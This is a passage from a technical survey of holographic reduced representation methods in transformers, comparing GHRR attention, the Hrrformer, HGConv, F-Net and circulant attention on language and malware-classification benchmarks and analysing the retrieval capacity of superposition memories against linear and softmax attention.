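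The two formulas look alike, but their factors come in a different order. In the standard formula, X is to the left of the learned matrix, so X W_q has one row per token and the scores compare tokens. In GHRR, W is on the left, and Λ encodes a single token. The rows of W_qΛ_q are m different views of that token, and the m × m table compares these views. The layer then blends the rows of the same token's value, so no information moves from one token to another.

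The table may not even depend on the token. If the query and key encode the token with the same angles, Λ_qΛ_k† is the identity matrix, and the scores are W_qW_k†. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the formula acts within one token, and call this "representation-level attention" to distinguish it from the usual attention over tokens.

Fourier HRR can't be used this way because it has m = 1. Each table then has a single entry, and the softmax of a single number is always 1, so the output is the unchanged value for every query and key. The Hrrformer avoids this only because it applies its softmax over the positions of the sequence instead.

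### One token in each row

To get attention over tokens, Yeung and colleagues bind each token to a matrix for its position. The matrix Eₜ has a 1 in row t and column t and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying by it keeps row t of the token's matrix and erases the rest. The layer adds up the results:

Q = E₁φ(x₁) + E₂φ(x₂) + … + E_Tφ(x_T)

Here φ(xₜ) = W_qΛ(xₜ) is the encoding of token t. K and V have the same form, with their own encoders. Row t of each matrix now depends only on token t, so entry (s, t) of QK† is the dot product of query s and key t. The remaining steps are the same as in softmax attention, and each of the D components acts as one head.

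One remaining difference, which Yeung and colleagues point out, is that the tokens pass through a random exponential map that turns their features into angles. The equations imply a second difference. Row t of Q is (Wₜ₁λ₁, Wₜ₂λ₂, …), where the λs are the diagonal entries of Λ(xₜ). A standard attention layer applies the same learned matrix at every position, and this matrix can combine any feature with any other. In GHRR, each position uses its own row of W, which only rescales and rotates the features one at a time. The network therefore has to learn which features matter separately for each position, and any mixing of features must come from the angles or from other layers.

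The assembled matrices also no longer behave like HRR vectors. K consists of rows from different tokens and is generally not unitary, so K† is not its inverse. Multiplying by K† computes T² dot products rather than unbinding anything.

### What the construction costs

For each token to have its own row in an m × m matrix, m must be at least the number of tokens, T. Yeung and colleagues treat m as the limit on the range of attention. They report that binding takes O(Dm³) time, compared with O(Dm²) for a Fourier HRR vector with the same total dimension. With m = T, the layer therefore needs time proportional to DT³ and stores DT² numbers for each of Q, K and V.

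GHRR attention scales worse with sequence length than softmax attention, which takes time proportional to DT²H' with D heads of width H'. GHRR attention takes T/H' times as long. For a sequence of 64 tokens and heads of width 64, the two take about the same time. For the 131,072-byte files on which Alam and colleagues ran the Hrrformer, with heads of width 32, GHRR attention would need about 4,096 times as many multiplications as softmax attention, all on complex numbers. The query matrix of a single head would have 17 billion entries, as many as the table of scores that the Hrrformer was designed to avoid. Giving each token a row of H' numbers instead of T would remove the extra computation, but the matrices would then be rectangular and the layer would be an ordinary attention head.

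So the layer has neither the fixed width of HRR nor the linear complexity of the Hrrformer. The terms summed to form Q occupy separate rows, so the sum does not compress them as a superposition in HRR would. Like softmax attention, the layer avoids crosstalk because it keeps every token.

Yeung and colleagues mention that the layer could encode more than m tokens if it let them overlap, but they leave that case aside. It is the interesting case for long sequences, because with 64 rows and 4,000 tokens, each row would have to hold about 62 tokens on average, and crosstalk would return.

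The softmax is a further difficulty for the claim that GHRR binding implements attention "by itself", because the construction needs it between the two products and it is not a binding operation. Yeung and colleagues defend its inclusion by pointing to other work on vector symbolic architectures that has used softmax in training. But without the softmax, one could use the associativity of matrix multiplication to compute K†V first and never form the table of scores, which is a version of linear attention. With the softmax, the layer must compute all T² scores before it mixes any values.

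The construction reproduces attention, but it does so by restoring the separate storage for each token and the comparison of every query with every key that HRR had removed. An attention head is already two matrix products with a softmax between them, so an algebra that binds by matrix multiplication can express it almost by definition. This supports the view that attention's power comes from the uncompressed table and the softmax over it, and gives little reason to credit the algebra.

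*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to standard self-attention. It interprets self-attention as an approximate vector symbolic architecture, in which queries and keys define roles, values fill them, and the attention weights perform a soft form of unbinding. If that interpretation is right, a transformer gets these operations from ordinary attention, without GHRR.

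### The language-model test

Yeung and colleagues replaced a transformer's attention with GHRR attention and trained the model to predict the next token on two text datasets, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A perplexity of 29 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. The figures are averages over five runs.

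This test replaced the simple matrices Eₜ with general position matrices, either random and fixed or learned. It also varied whether Q, K and V shared the same matrices and whether the heads did, which gave eight variants. The ranges below cover both the fixed and learned versions.

| Model | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 29.16 | 94.78 |
| GHRR, one set of position matrices shared by everything | 27.54 | 93.93–93.98 |
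| GHRR, separate sets for Q, K and V, for heads, or for both | 27.55–27.60 | 91.51–91.68 |

Every variant beat the standard transformer. The standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.23, so chance variation between runs can't explain the gaps. On WikiText-2, the correct token received about 6% more probability on (geometric) average. The two models had a similar number of weights, though GHRR had a few more when the position matrices were learned. In one respect, this is better evidence than there is for the Hrrformer, because next-token prediction needs content to move between positions.

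This result is much weaker evidence that binding caused the gain. The GHRR model differs from the standard one in at least three ways: it passes tokens through a fixed random map, it replaces the usual learned projections, and it supplies position information by multiplication in every block, whereas the standard transformer adds position vectors once, before the first block. On Penn Treebank, about three-quarters of the gain disappeared when everything shared one set of position matrices, which suggests that position information accounts for a good part of it. The obvious control is a standard transformer with position information in every block, but Yeung and colleagues don't report one.

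The general position matrices raise another problem if they are full matrices, because every row of Q, K and V is then a mixture of all the tokens, and the softmax compares mixtures. In principle this loses no information, since T mixtures of T tokens are usually enough to solve for each token. But the model that scored 27.54 would then not be the one that Yeung and colleagues showed to be equivalent to attention over tokens. Causal masking would also be affected, because hiding later columns of the table would not hide later tokens, which the earlier rows already contain. The test would still be sound if the model predicted only the token after the end of each window, but the main text doesn't specify whether it did. A serious leak would normally push perplexity towards 1, so scores of 27 and 91 are evidence against one, though a small leak is harder to rule out.

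The training sets are also small, with roughly two million words in WikiText-2 and about one million in Penn Treebank. A model can easily overfit on so little text, and a layer with fewer learned ways to transform its features might do better for that reason alone. Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. WikiText-2 has the larger vocabulary and is normally harder at word level, so a score of 29 there against 95 on Penn Treebank suggests that the two tests used different tokens. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing the models within each column. They show that GHRR attention trains and can compete with softmax attention on short stretches of text, but not that it would keep its lead with more data. Long contexts would also take a lot of compute to test, because m is tied to the number of tokens.

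### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later papers from the same group focus on hardware. *Scalable Symbolic Reasoning with Matrix-Based Brain-Inspired Representations and Vector-Space Acceleration* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents GHRR as a way to encode order without the permutations that Fourier HRR needs. *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration for Scaling Matrix-Based Brain-Inspired Representations* (Chung, Lillemark and colleagues, 2026) explains that a permutation moves every entry of a vector through memory and does almost no arithmetic, while matrix multiplication suits the circuits that accelerators already have.

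They also concede that turning every entry into a matrix requires more computation and storage, which limits how far GHRR can scale. After encoding, they therefore flatten the D matrices into one vector of Dm² numbers, so that the similarity of two GHRR vectors is an ordinary dot product with exactly the same result. Their chip design ran 1.36 to 1.56 times as fast as a PyTorch program on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and was 16 to 19 times as energy-efficient. This approach helps with classification, where a system compares an encoded input with a list of stored vectors. It would do less for attention, where the matrix products are the computationally demanding steps.

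The same paper describes the earlier experiments on GHRR as "limited to small-scale tests of non-commutativity and decoding accuracy". Yeung and Imani co-wrote it, but this description omits the language-model test. In *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Chung, Yeung and colleagues went back to commutative binding, using encoders based on Fourier HRR in a model that learns how states change in response to actions. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a larger language model with GHRR attention, or an independent repeat of the test on WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank.

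## The case that query-key matching is not needed

A transformer layer must let positions influence one another, but it can do this without comparing queries with keys. F-Net mixes positions with a Fourier transform, and other models use a convolution. If such a layer is as accurate as the Hrrformer on a task, the queries, keys and binding add little on that task. The strongest evidence for this view is HGConv, a later model from the group that developed the Hrrformer. HGConv has no queries or keys, and it beats the Hrrformer on every malware test the group reports.

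### F-Net's fixed mixing

For a sequence x₀, …, x_{T−1}, the Fourier transform along positions gives position k the vector

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πi·nk/T)

Every output is a sum of all the input vectors, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1 that depends only on the positions n and k, not on the content. With two positions, the outputs are x₀ + x₁ and x₀ − x₁. F-Net also applies a Fourier transform along the features of each vector, then keeps only the real part. All the learning in an F-Net block takes place in the feed-forward network that follows, which processes each position separately.

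Lee-Thorp and colleagues pretrained F-Net the same way as BERT, a standard transformer for analysing text, and tested both on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They also tried other replacements for attention.

| How positions mix | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention (BERT) | 83.3 |
| Fourier transform, with attention in the last two layers | 80.6 |
| Learned matrices, the same for every input | 77.0 |
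| Fourier transform (F-Net) | 76.7 |
| Random matrices | 56.6 |
| No mixing | 49.3 |

F-Net, which replaces attention with a Fourier transform, reaches 92% of BERT's score and trains 80% faster on GPUs. Using learned mixing matrices instead of the Fourier transform adds only 0.3 points, but random matrices do far worse, so the structure of the mixing matters.

The gap between F-Net and BERT varies by task. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, F-Net scores 95 and BERT 93. On judging whether a sentence answers a question, where guessing scores about 50, F-Net scores 80 and BERT 91. On rating how similar two sentences are, F-Net scores 79 and BERT 89. Fixed mixing seems to be good enough when the label depends on the overall content, but it seems to lower the score more when the model has to relate one part of the input to another.

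### The Hrrformer's lead over F-Net

In 2023, Alam and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They credited the Hrrformer's lead over F-Net to rebuilding the logic of attention. F-Net was a natural comparison because both models rely on the fast Fourier transform, but the two differ in more than query-key matching.

The Hrrformer's attention weights depend on the content of the file, as mentioned earlier, but the Hrrformer also has more learned weights than F-Net. On EMBER, its attention layer has four learned matrices of 256 × 256, or 262,144 weights, while F-Net's mixing layer has none. The feed-forward network in each model has another 262,144, so a Hrrformer block has twice as many learned weights as an F-Net block. The GLUE results suggest that learned mixing alone gains little, but those models had many layers. The extra matrices could matter more in the single-layer models used for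 EMBER.

F-Net is also badly suited to a single layer followed by average pooling, for a reason unrelated to queries and keys. Averaging Xₖ over all positions k cancels every input except the first, leaving x₀. With two positions, for instance, the average of x₀ + x₁ and x₀ − x₁ is x₀. The mixed vectors can therefore give the classifier information about the rest of the file only through the nonlinear steps between the mixing and the average. On EMBER, x₀ is useless because every Windows program starts with the same byte. The original vectors still reach the average by the path around the layer, so the file's content isn't lost. The handicap follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured its size.

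A fairer test would keep the Hrrformer's learned matrices and softmax but compute each position's score with a single learned projection, without binding. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published this test.

### HGConv's layer

Alam, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection*, introduced HGConv. Leaving out normalisation, the layer has four steps:

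1. Bind the vector at each position with a learned filter f: yₜ = f ⊛ xₜ
2. Convolve along positions, then apply a nonlinear function: hₜ = GELU(Σⱼ cⱼ ⊙ yₜ₋ⱼ + b ⊙ yₜ)
3. Unbind with another learned filter g: zₜ = g† ⊛ hₜ
4. Pass the result through a gate and add the input: xₜ + (A zₜ) ⊙ σ(B zₜ)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors cⱼ form the convolution kernel, and each cⱼ sets how much each feature at position t receives from j positions back. The function σ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and A and B are matrices. Training fixes f, c, b, g, A and B, so the layer mixes positions in the same way for every file, without comparing queries with keys.

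Binding and unbinding take O(TH log H) time, and the convolution takes O(TH log T) with a Fourier transform along the sequence. Alam and colleagues treat H as constant and give the total as O(T log T). This grows slightly faster than the Hrrformer's linear time, but HGConv is faster in practice, probably because its learned matrices require fewer multiplications. At a width of 256, A and B require 131,072 multiplications per position, while the Hrrformer's attention and feed-forward matrices require 524,288.

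### What remains of binding in HGConv

Binding with a fixed vector is a linear map on the features, equivalent to multiplying by a circulant matrix, an H × H matrix in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place. At a width of 256, a circulant matrix has 256 free entries, while a general matrix has 65,536.

The unbinding step adds no expressive power. If G is the circulant matrix for g†, then A zₜ = A(G hₜ) = (AG)hₜ, and AG is another H × H matrix. The same is true for B. A network without the unbinding step could therefore compute the same function by learning AG and BG directly. The step might still affect training.

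Unbinding is invertible, so it can weaken some frequencies and strengthen others but removes nothing, although Alam and colleagues expect it to discard features that the convolution has mixed too much. The binding step is harder to dismiss, because it lets each channel of the convolution receive a blend of features. An ordinary learned matrix would also do this, but with more computation.

In HRR, binding has a symbolic meaning because different items get different keys. HGConv binds every position with the same filter, so the binding doesn't distinguish one position from another. For example, binding the earlier width-4 vectors v₁ and v₂ with the same key k₁ and adding the results gives k₁ ⊛ (v₁ + v₂). Unbinding with k₁ then returns v₁ + v₂ = (2, 2, 0, 2), and the algebra provides no way to separate v₁ from v₂.

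HGConv's filters g and f are also independent of each other, and a nonlinear function comes between them, so unbinding does not undo the binding. Only a linear layer that has few parameters and takes little compute remains of HRR. This layer may be useful, but the HGConv paper has no ablation of the binding steps that would show it.

### Malware detection with windows of 32 bytes

On EMBER, HGConv reaches 93.56% accuracy at 16,384 bytes and the Hrrformer reaches 91.03%, so HGConv makes 28% fewer errors. It is more accurate by 2.1 to 5.3 points at all ten file lengths, and the Hrrformer takes 1.4 to 5.7 times as long per epoch. S4, a state-space model that mixes positions with a very long convolution, has a best accuracy of 91.39%.

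Part of HGConv's lead may come from differences in training. The Hrrformer's scores and times are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so Alam and colleagues evidently did not retrain it. HGConv used the same width, depth, batch sizes and number of epochs, but a learning rate ten times higher, a different schedule and softened training labels.

The other two datasets are used to classify malicious programs by family. The Kaggle set, from a 2015 Microsoft competition, has 10,868 Windows programs from nine families, both as raw bytes and as human-readable assembly code. Alam and colleagues also used the 20 largest families, with 4,664 apps, from Drebin, a collection of Android malware. They used each app both as a compressed file (APK) and as an uncompressed archive (TAR). The scores below are mean accuracies from ten-fold cross-validation. The SHWeL row gives results for the nearest-neighbour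 version of an older method that compares files by hashing, without a neural network.

| Model | Kaggle, raw | Kaggle, assembly | Drebin, APK | Drebin, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.68 | 95.60 | 40.13 | 69.50 |
| F-Net | 93.17 | 95.74 | 69.41 | 80.98 |
| Hrrformer | 94.41 | 98.52 | 57.28 | 84.07 |
| S4 | 96.44 | 98.66 | 88.38 | 87.94 |
| SHWeL | 97.6 | 97.3 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| HGConv | **98.86** | **99.63** | **90.15** | **91.86** |

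Alam and colleagues summarise HGConv's results as 99.3% on Kaggle and 91.0% on Drebin, each close to the average for that dataset's two formats. HGConv is the only neural network here that beats the hashing method on all four tests.

These results weaken the argument based on the Hrrformer's lead over F-Net. The Hrrformer is 1.2 to 3.1 points ahead on three of the four tests but 12.1 points behind on compressed Android apps, and F-Net has the higher average. F-Net also beats the standard transformer on all four, but that comparison is less informative because a transformer that scores 40% where other models score 70% to 90% may have trained badly. The paper lists detailed training settings only for HGConv.

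Although the convolution is called global, its kernel covers only 32 positions on all three malware datasets, and the model has one layer. Each position therefore receives information only from itself and the 31 bytes before it, except that the first few bytes also receive some from the end of the sequence because the convolution wraps around. The model then averages all positions and applies a linear classifier. This is equivalent to giving each window of 32 bytes a score, which can depend on the window's position, and averaging the scores. The model has the highest accuracy on every dataset even though two instructions a thousand bytes apart never interact.

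HGConv's results also make crosstalk a less convincing explanation for the Hrrformer's decline on long files. HGConv has no superposition that fills up as the file gets longer, yet it lost 1.25 points between 16,384 and 131,072 bytes, compared with the Hrrformer's 1.57. Batch sizes shrank in the same way for both models. Small batches, or the larger number of uninformative windows in the average, could account for much of the decline in both.

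HGConv also does well on LRA, averaging 81.13 over the five tasks, about 20 points above the deeper Hrrformer. It too fails Path-X, however. On the film reviews it scores 88.15% with two layers and a kernel of 7 characters, so each position can draw on at most 13 characters before averaging.

### Circular convolution along positions

HRR binding convolves along the features and does not mix positions, while HGConv's second step convolves along the positions. This second kind of convolution combines vectors from different places in the sequence, with weights that depend only on the distance between them. Some recent models use it in place of attention, but they are not HRR models, even when their names include "circular convolution" or "circulant".

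Yamada (2025), in *CAT*, computes one score per position in each head with a single learned projection, applies a softmax over the positions, and uses the resulting weights wⱼ in a circular convolution:

outputₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ vₜ₊ⱼ

CAT's weights depend on the input, but a token's score also sets the weights given to other tokens. The score of token 5 sets how much position 0 takes from token 5 and how much position 1 takes from token 6. Yamada compared CAT with softmax attention in image classification on ImageNet and language modelling on WikiText-103. A mixed version of CAT keeps softmax attention in half the layers.

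| Test | Softmax attention | CAT | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy, average pooling | 64.6 | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| Image accuracy, special classification token | 57.4 | 55.9 | 59.3 |
| Perplexity, filling in masked words | 9.82 | 8.32 | 7.54 |
| Perplexity, predicting the next word | 27.84 | 32.36 | 27.68 |

The image rows are for the larger of two models, and the perplexities (lower is better) are for GPT-2 small. CAT does best where pooling collects content from every position and does clearly worse at predicting the next word. Yamada also lists CAT's complexity for next-word prediction as quadratic.

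Yamada's image model has an ablation that the Hrrformer lacks. Restoring separate queries and keys, and taking the dot product of each query with the average of all keys, raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 69.6%. A variant that computed only the values from the input, not the weights, scored 62.5%. These results suggest that input-dependent weights help but need not come from queries and keys. However, averaging the keys prevents a query from matching a particular token, so the ablation doesn't test full query-key matching. The image models were also weak. They trained for 50 epochs, and their best accuracy is far below the 81.8% of DeiT-B, a standard vision transformer, on the same dataset.

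Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers are Circulant Attention Learners*, keep the queries and keys. They noticed that the attention tables of trained vision transformers often have nearly the same pattern in every row, shifted along with the query. Their layer enforces this pattern by averaging the query-key scores over all pairs of positions that are the same distance and direction apart:

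aⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ qₜ · kₜ₊ⱼ / √d

A softmax over the aⱼ gives the weights for a convolution, and Fourier transforms reduce the computation to O(T log T). For images, the shift j covers both rows and columns. With this layer, accuracy on ImageNet rises from 72.2% to 75.0% for the smallest version of DeiT, from 79.8% to 81.0% for the middle version, and from 81.8% to 82.3% for the largest.

These models process 196 image patches, so a strong match between one query and one key contributes only 1/196 of its strength to the average. A layer that nearly erases individual matches still beats ordinary attention at image classification, which supports the view that the task does not depend on them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Han and colleagues also added a module that reweights the tokens, and the gain shrinks as the models grow.

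### Binding whole inputs instead of tokens

Binding can also be useful in a transformer without replacing attention. *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) uses it to run several inputs through a network at once. It binds each input with its own fixed key, adds up the results, runs the network on the sum, and unbinds a separate output for each input. HGConv uses a single filter, but the different keys here let binding keep the items in a sum separable, as Plate designed it to do.

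The image network binds by circular convolution along the feature dimension, using random keys that meet Plate's condition. It unbinds with learned matrices. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, its accuracy is 96.93% when it processes two images at once and 95.58% when it processes four. The ordinary network, which processes one image at a time, reaches 96.82%.

The transformer version, MIMOFormer, binds inputs by multiplying them entry by entry with random vectors of +1 and −1. It builds on Performer because softmax attention reduces each query-key pair to a single score, so the scores of different inputs would blend irreversibly. On LRA, its average accuracy is 1.07 points below Performer's when it processes two inputs at once and 3.43 points below with four.

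Menet and colleagues retrained Performer with a better set-up. Its Retrieval score rose from 53.82 to 81.58 and its LRA average from 51.41 to 60.04, less than a point below the deeper Hrrformer's 60.83. They also noticed that the Hrrformer's attention scores form only a diagonal, as described earlier.

Imprecise query-key matching does harm on associative recall. On this task, MIMOFormer scores 96.52% with inputs in superposition, close to the 98.48% of a softmax transformer that handles one input at a time. DataMUX, an earlier method that also superposes inputs but mixes their attention scores, scores 20.04%. Its developers had reported high performance on language-understanding tasks with up to 40 inputs at once, but according to Menet and colleagues, none of those tasks requires attention layers.

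## What a fixed-width superposition can retrieve

Associative recall is hard for an HRR store because each extra pair adds noise to every answer without strengthening the wanted value. For random vectors at the Hrrformer's settings, the calculated noise is 8 to 64 times as large as the signal. Training could produce vectors that interfere less than random ones, but there is little room for improvement when sequences are much longer than the head is wide.

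### Signal and noise

Suppose a head of width H' stores T pairs in one superposition. The keys have Fourier magnitudes of 1, the values have length 1, and their directions are random. A query equal to k₁ then retrieves

v̂ = v₁ + k̄₁ ⊛ k₂ ⊛ v₂ + … + k̄₁ ⊛ k_T ⊛ v_T

To test whether v̂ contains v₁, one takes the dot product of the two. The first term contributes v₁ · v₁ = 1, which is the signal. Each of the other T − 1 terms also has length 1, because convolution with a key of unit Fourier magnitudes doesn't change a vector's length. Their directions are unrelated to v₁, so each contributes a dot product with mean 0 and variance 1/H'. The variances add up, which gives the noise a standard deviation of

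√((T − 1)/H')

The next table applies this to the sizes Alam and colleagues used. Its last column gives the chance that the right value outscores one randomly chosen wrong value.

| Setting | T | H' | Noise (signal = 1) | Right value wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4,000 | 64 | 7.9 | 53.6% |
| EMBER | 16,384 | 32 | 22.6 | 51.2% |
| EMBER, longest files | 131,072 | 32 | 64.0 | 50.4% |

These figures are consistent with the finding that the network only guessed when it used v̂ directly. The cosine similarity in the published layer doesn't change the ratio, because it divides signal and noise by the same lengths. Several heads could reduce the noise by storing the same pairs under unrelated keys. If all eight did so and the model averaged their scores, the noise would fall to 2.8 for Text and 8.0 for EMBER at 16,384 bytes, both still well above the signal.

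Plate's random keys add some noise because they don't have unit magnitudes, but with thousands of pairs this noise is negligible compared with the crosstalk. Retrieval with the Hrrformer's exact inverse can be less accurate.

### The capacity law

A more general analysis leads to the same ratio. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that store a sequence of M symbols in N numbers. The network binds each symbol to a key for its place in the sequence and adds up the results. To read a symbol back, it compares the unbound vector with all D symbols in the alphabet and picks the highest score. For large M, the accuracy depends only on D and on

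s = √(N/M)

Here s is the difference between the average scores of right and wrong symbols, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With N = H' and M = T, s is the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous calculation.

The law assumes that the entries of the symbol vectors are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the operation that generates successive keys preserves the mean and variance of the entries, and that the keys remain unrelated for about N steps. N must be large enough that the sum of many small contributions follows a normal distribution. Frady and colleagues warn that the law's predictions become too optimistic for extremely long sequences, when the keys stop being independent. A Hrrformer head with a width of 64 and 4,000 positions has far more than N positions, so the law applies to it only if its keys are independent for some other reason.

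Within these assumptions, the type of vector has little effect on retrieval. In simulations, HRRs with circular convolution, complex vectors of magnitude 1, vectors of +1 and −1 with permutations, and random orthogonal matrices all followed the predicted curves. This is consistent with the finding that, at equal total size, matrix size made little difference to GHRR's capacity for products of one or two vectors. It also explains why redundant copies helped the Associative LSTM, since c copies multiply N by c.

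For low error rates, Frady and colleagues derive a formula for the sensitivity required:

s² ≈ 4 [ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)]

where ε is the error rate. With 256 candidates, one for each possible byte, and an error rate of 1%, this gives s² ≈ 38. Their more accurate version of the formula gives 31, so each stored pair needs about 31 numbers. By this estimate, a head of width 64 can hold two pairs and a head of width 32 can hold one, though the law is only rough for so few pairs. Storing 4,000 pairs would take about 124,000 numbers, and storing 16,384 would take about 509,000.

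Capacity looks better when measured in bits because that measure also counts partly reliable answers. Plate's earlier analysis gave at least 0.16 bits per number. Frady and colleagues found a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per number for an alphabet of 27 symbols and more than 0.5 for large alphabets, though many of the answers are wrong at that point. At the rate for large alphabets, the 256 numbers in the superpositions of the malware model's eight heads can hold about 130 bits in total. A file of 16,384 bytes can contain up to 131,072 bits.

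A better readout can raise these limits. Frady and colleagues also tested a Wiener filter, which corrects for correlations between the stored vectors. When M × D is no larger than about N, the filter removes much of the crosstalk and can recover many bits per number. In the Hrrformer, M × D is well above N.

No readout could recover arbitrary values from the superposition. For fixed keys, the superposition is a linear function of the values. With 4,000 values of width 64, it provides 64 equations for 256,000 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of values produce the same superposition. This argument applies to HRR stores in general, whether the keys are trained or random. Retrieval can succeed only if the values come from a restricted set available to the readout, as in Plate's clean-up memory.

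### Three sizes of memory

Linear attention reduces the noise by using a larger store. If one removes the softmax from attention, the output for a query q becomes

Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The sum in brackets is an H' × H' matrix built from one outer product per pair. A model can update it as each token arrives, without storing the tokens. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another. Practical versions usually pass the queries and keys through a function φ first and divide the output by a running total, to bring the result closer to softmax attention.

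An HRR superposition is a compressed version of this matrix. The matrix below is the sum of the outer products for the two pairs in the width-4 example, with a row for each entry of the keys and a column for each entry of the values.

| | Value entry 0 | Value entry 1 | Value entry 2 | Value entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key entry 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key entry 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key entry 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
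| Key entry 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Multiplying each row by the matching entry of k₁ and adding the rows gives (1, 0, 1, 2), which is exactly v₁. The second pair adds no error because the two keys are orthogonal. Circular convolution instead adds the cells along each wrapped diagonal, where the row and column numbers have the same sum modulo 4. The cells whose row and column numbers add up to 0 or 4 contain 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the first entry of β is 2. The other diagonals give 0, 2 and 2. Unbinding this β = (2, 0, 2, 2) with k₁ gave (1, 1, 3, 1), with an error vector as long as v₁.

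Because the order of addition doesn't matter, β can be computed from linear attention's matrix for any number of pairs. The matrix can't be recovered from β, which is smaller by a factor of H' and has correspondingly more noise. In linear attention, each unwanted pair contributes (kᵢ · k₁)(vᵢ · v₁) to the score, with variance 1/H'² for random vectors. The noise is therefore √(T − 1)/H', which follows the same capacity law with N = H'².

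| | HRR | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per head | H' | H'² | 2TH' |
| Text, T = 4,000 | 64 | 4,096 | 512,000 |
| EMBER, T = 16,384 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Noise on Text | 7.9 | 0.99 | None from superposition |
| Noise on EMBER | 22.6 | 4.0 | None from superposition |

Softmax attention has no superposition to cause noise, but its queries can still confuse similar keys, a form of interference that Dhayalkar also describes.

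Linear attention also has a capacity limit. Schlag and colleagues point out that it retrieves without error only if the keys are orthogonal, and that a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal keys. With more than d keys, a query matches several of them and returns a mixture of their values. They demonstrated this effect on synthetic retrieval tasks. The function φ can raise the limit by mapping keys to more dimensions, but this enlarges the matrix.

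Compressing the matrix further into an HRR vector saves surprisingly little computation. At the width of 512 used for Text, writing to and reading from linear attention's matrices takes about 65,500 multiplications per position across eight heads. Multiplying by the four learned matrices, which the Hrrformer also needs, takes over a million. But a program's speed also depends on things other than its number of multiplications. In the Hrrformer paper's speed test on Text, the six-layer Hrrformer was about five times as fast as a six-layer Linear Transformer.

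#### Overwriting old pairs

A matrix memory can also make better use of its space by replacing old content. If a program reuses a variable name, for example, the same key first belongs to v_old and later to v_new. A plain sum returns v_old + v_new. Schlag and colleagues replaced the sum with the delta rule, which first looks up the value v̄ that the memory currently returns for the key k and then writes only the difference:

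W_new = W + η(v − v̄)kᵀ

Here η is a write strength between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. With η = 1 and a key of length 1, the updated memory returns only v_new for k, and values stored under keys orthogonal to k don't change. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, adds that the rule leaves the memory unchanged when a pair is already stored correctly, whereas plain addition writes it again. According to *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), the delta rule gives a better trade-off between recall and memory size than plain addition.

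The delta rule doesn't work for an HRR store with keys of unit Fourier magnitude. Unbinding with k and binding the result to k again returns the whole superposition, because k ⊛ (k̄ ⊛ β) = β. Subtracting the old value at full strength therefore erases every other pair as well. At lower strength, the rule becomes

β_new = (1 − η)β + η k ⊛ v

so all the old pairs fade equally, whatever their keys. Frady and colleagues analysed this kind of fading and found that it lets a store process an endless stream by forgetting older items. For a sequence of fixed length, it brought no benefit.

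### Associative recall and copying

Any memory of fixed size has a limit that doesn't depend on how its vectors are arranged. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ states, so a model that must answer from the memory alone can produce at most 2ᵇ different strings. With D symbols, there are Dᴸ strings of length L. The probability of copying a random one correctly is therefore at most

2ᵇ / Dᴸ

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of argument to show that models with a fixed-size state can't copy long strings. It also proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the transformer's size.

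The proven limit on copying applies to the causal version of the Hrrformer sketched earlier, which would carry only a superposition and a running total from one token to the next. With the six layers and eight heads used for Text, it would carry 3,120 numbers. At four bytes each, these could hold at most 12,480 random bytes. At the half bit per number that Frady and colleagues found for random vectors, the superpositions would hold about 190 bytes.

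The published Hrrformer doesn't have this limit because it keeps a separate vector for each position throughout. Its obstacle to copying, as described earlier, is that its layers don't move values between positions.

Experiments with trained models show that a fixed-size memory limits retrieval in practice. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the list was long enough, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, which has a fixed-size state. This result is relevant to HRR only by analogy, since Mamba updates its state differently and that state holds far more numbers than a Hrrformer head's.

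*Zoology*, by Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), measured how much recall matters in ordinary text. They compared transformers with gated convolutions, which mix positions by convolution and multiply the result by values computed from the input. On the Pile, a large text collection, the gated convolutions' perplexity was up to 2.1 points worse. Arora and colleagues attributed 82% of the gap to associative recall, such as completing a phrase from earlier in the same text. On associative recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

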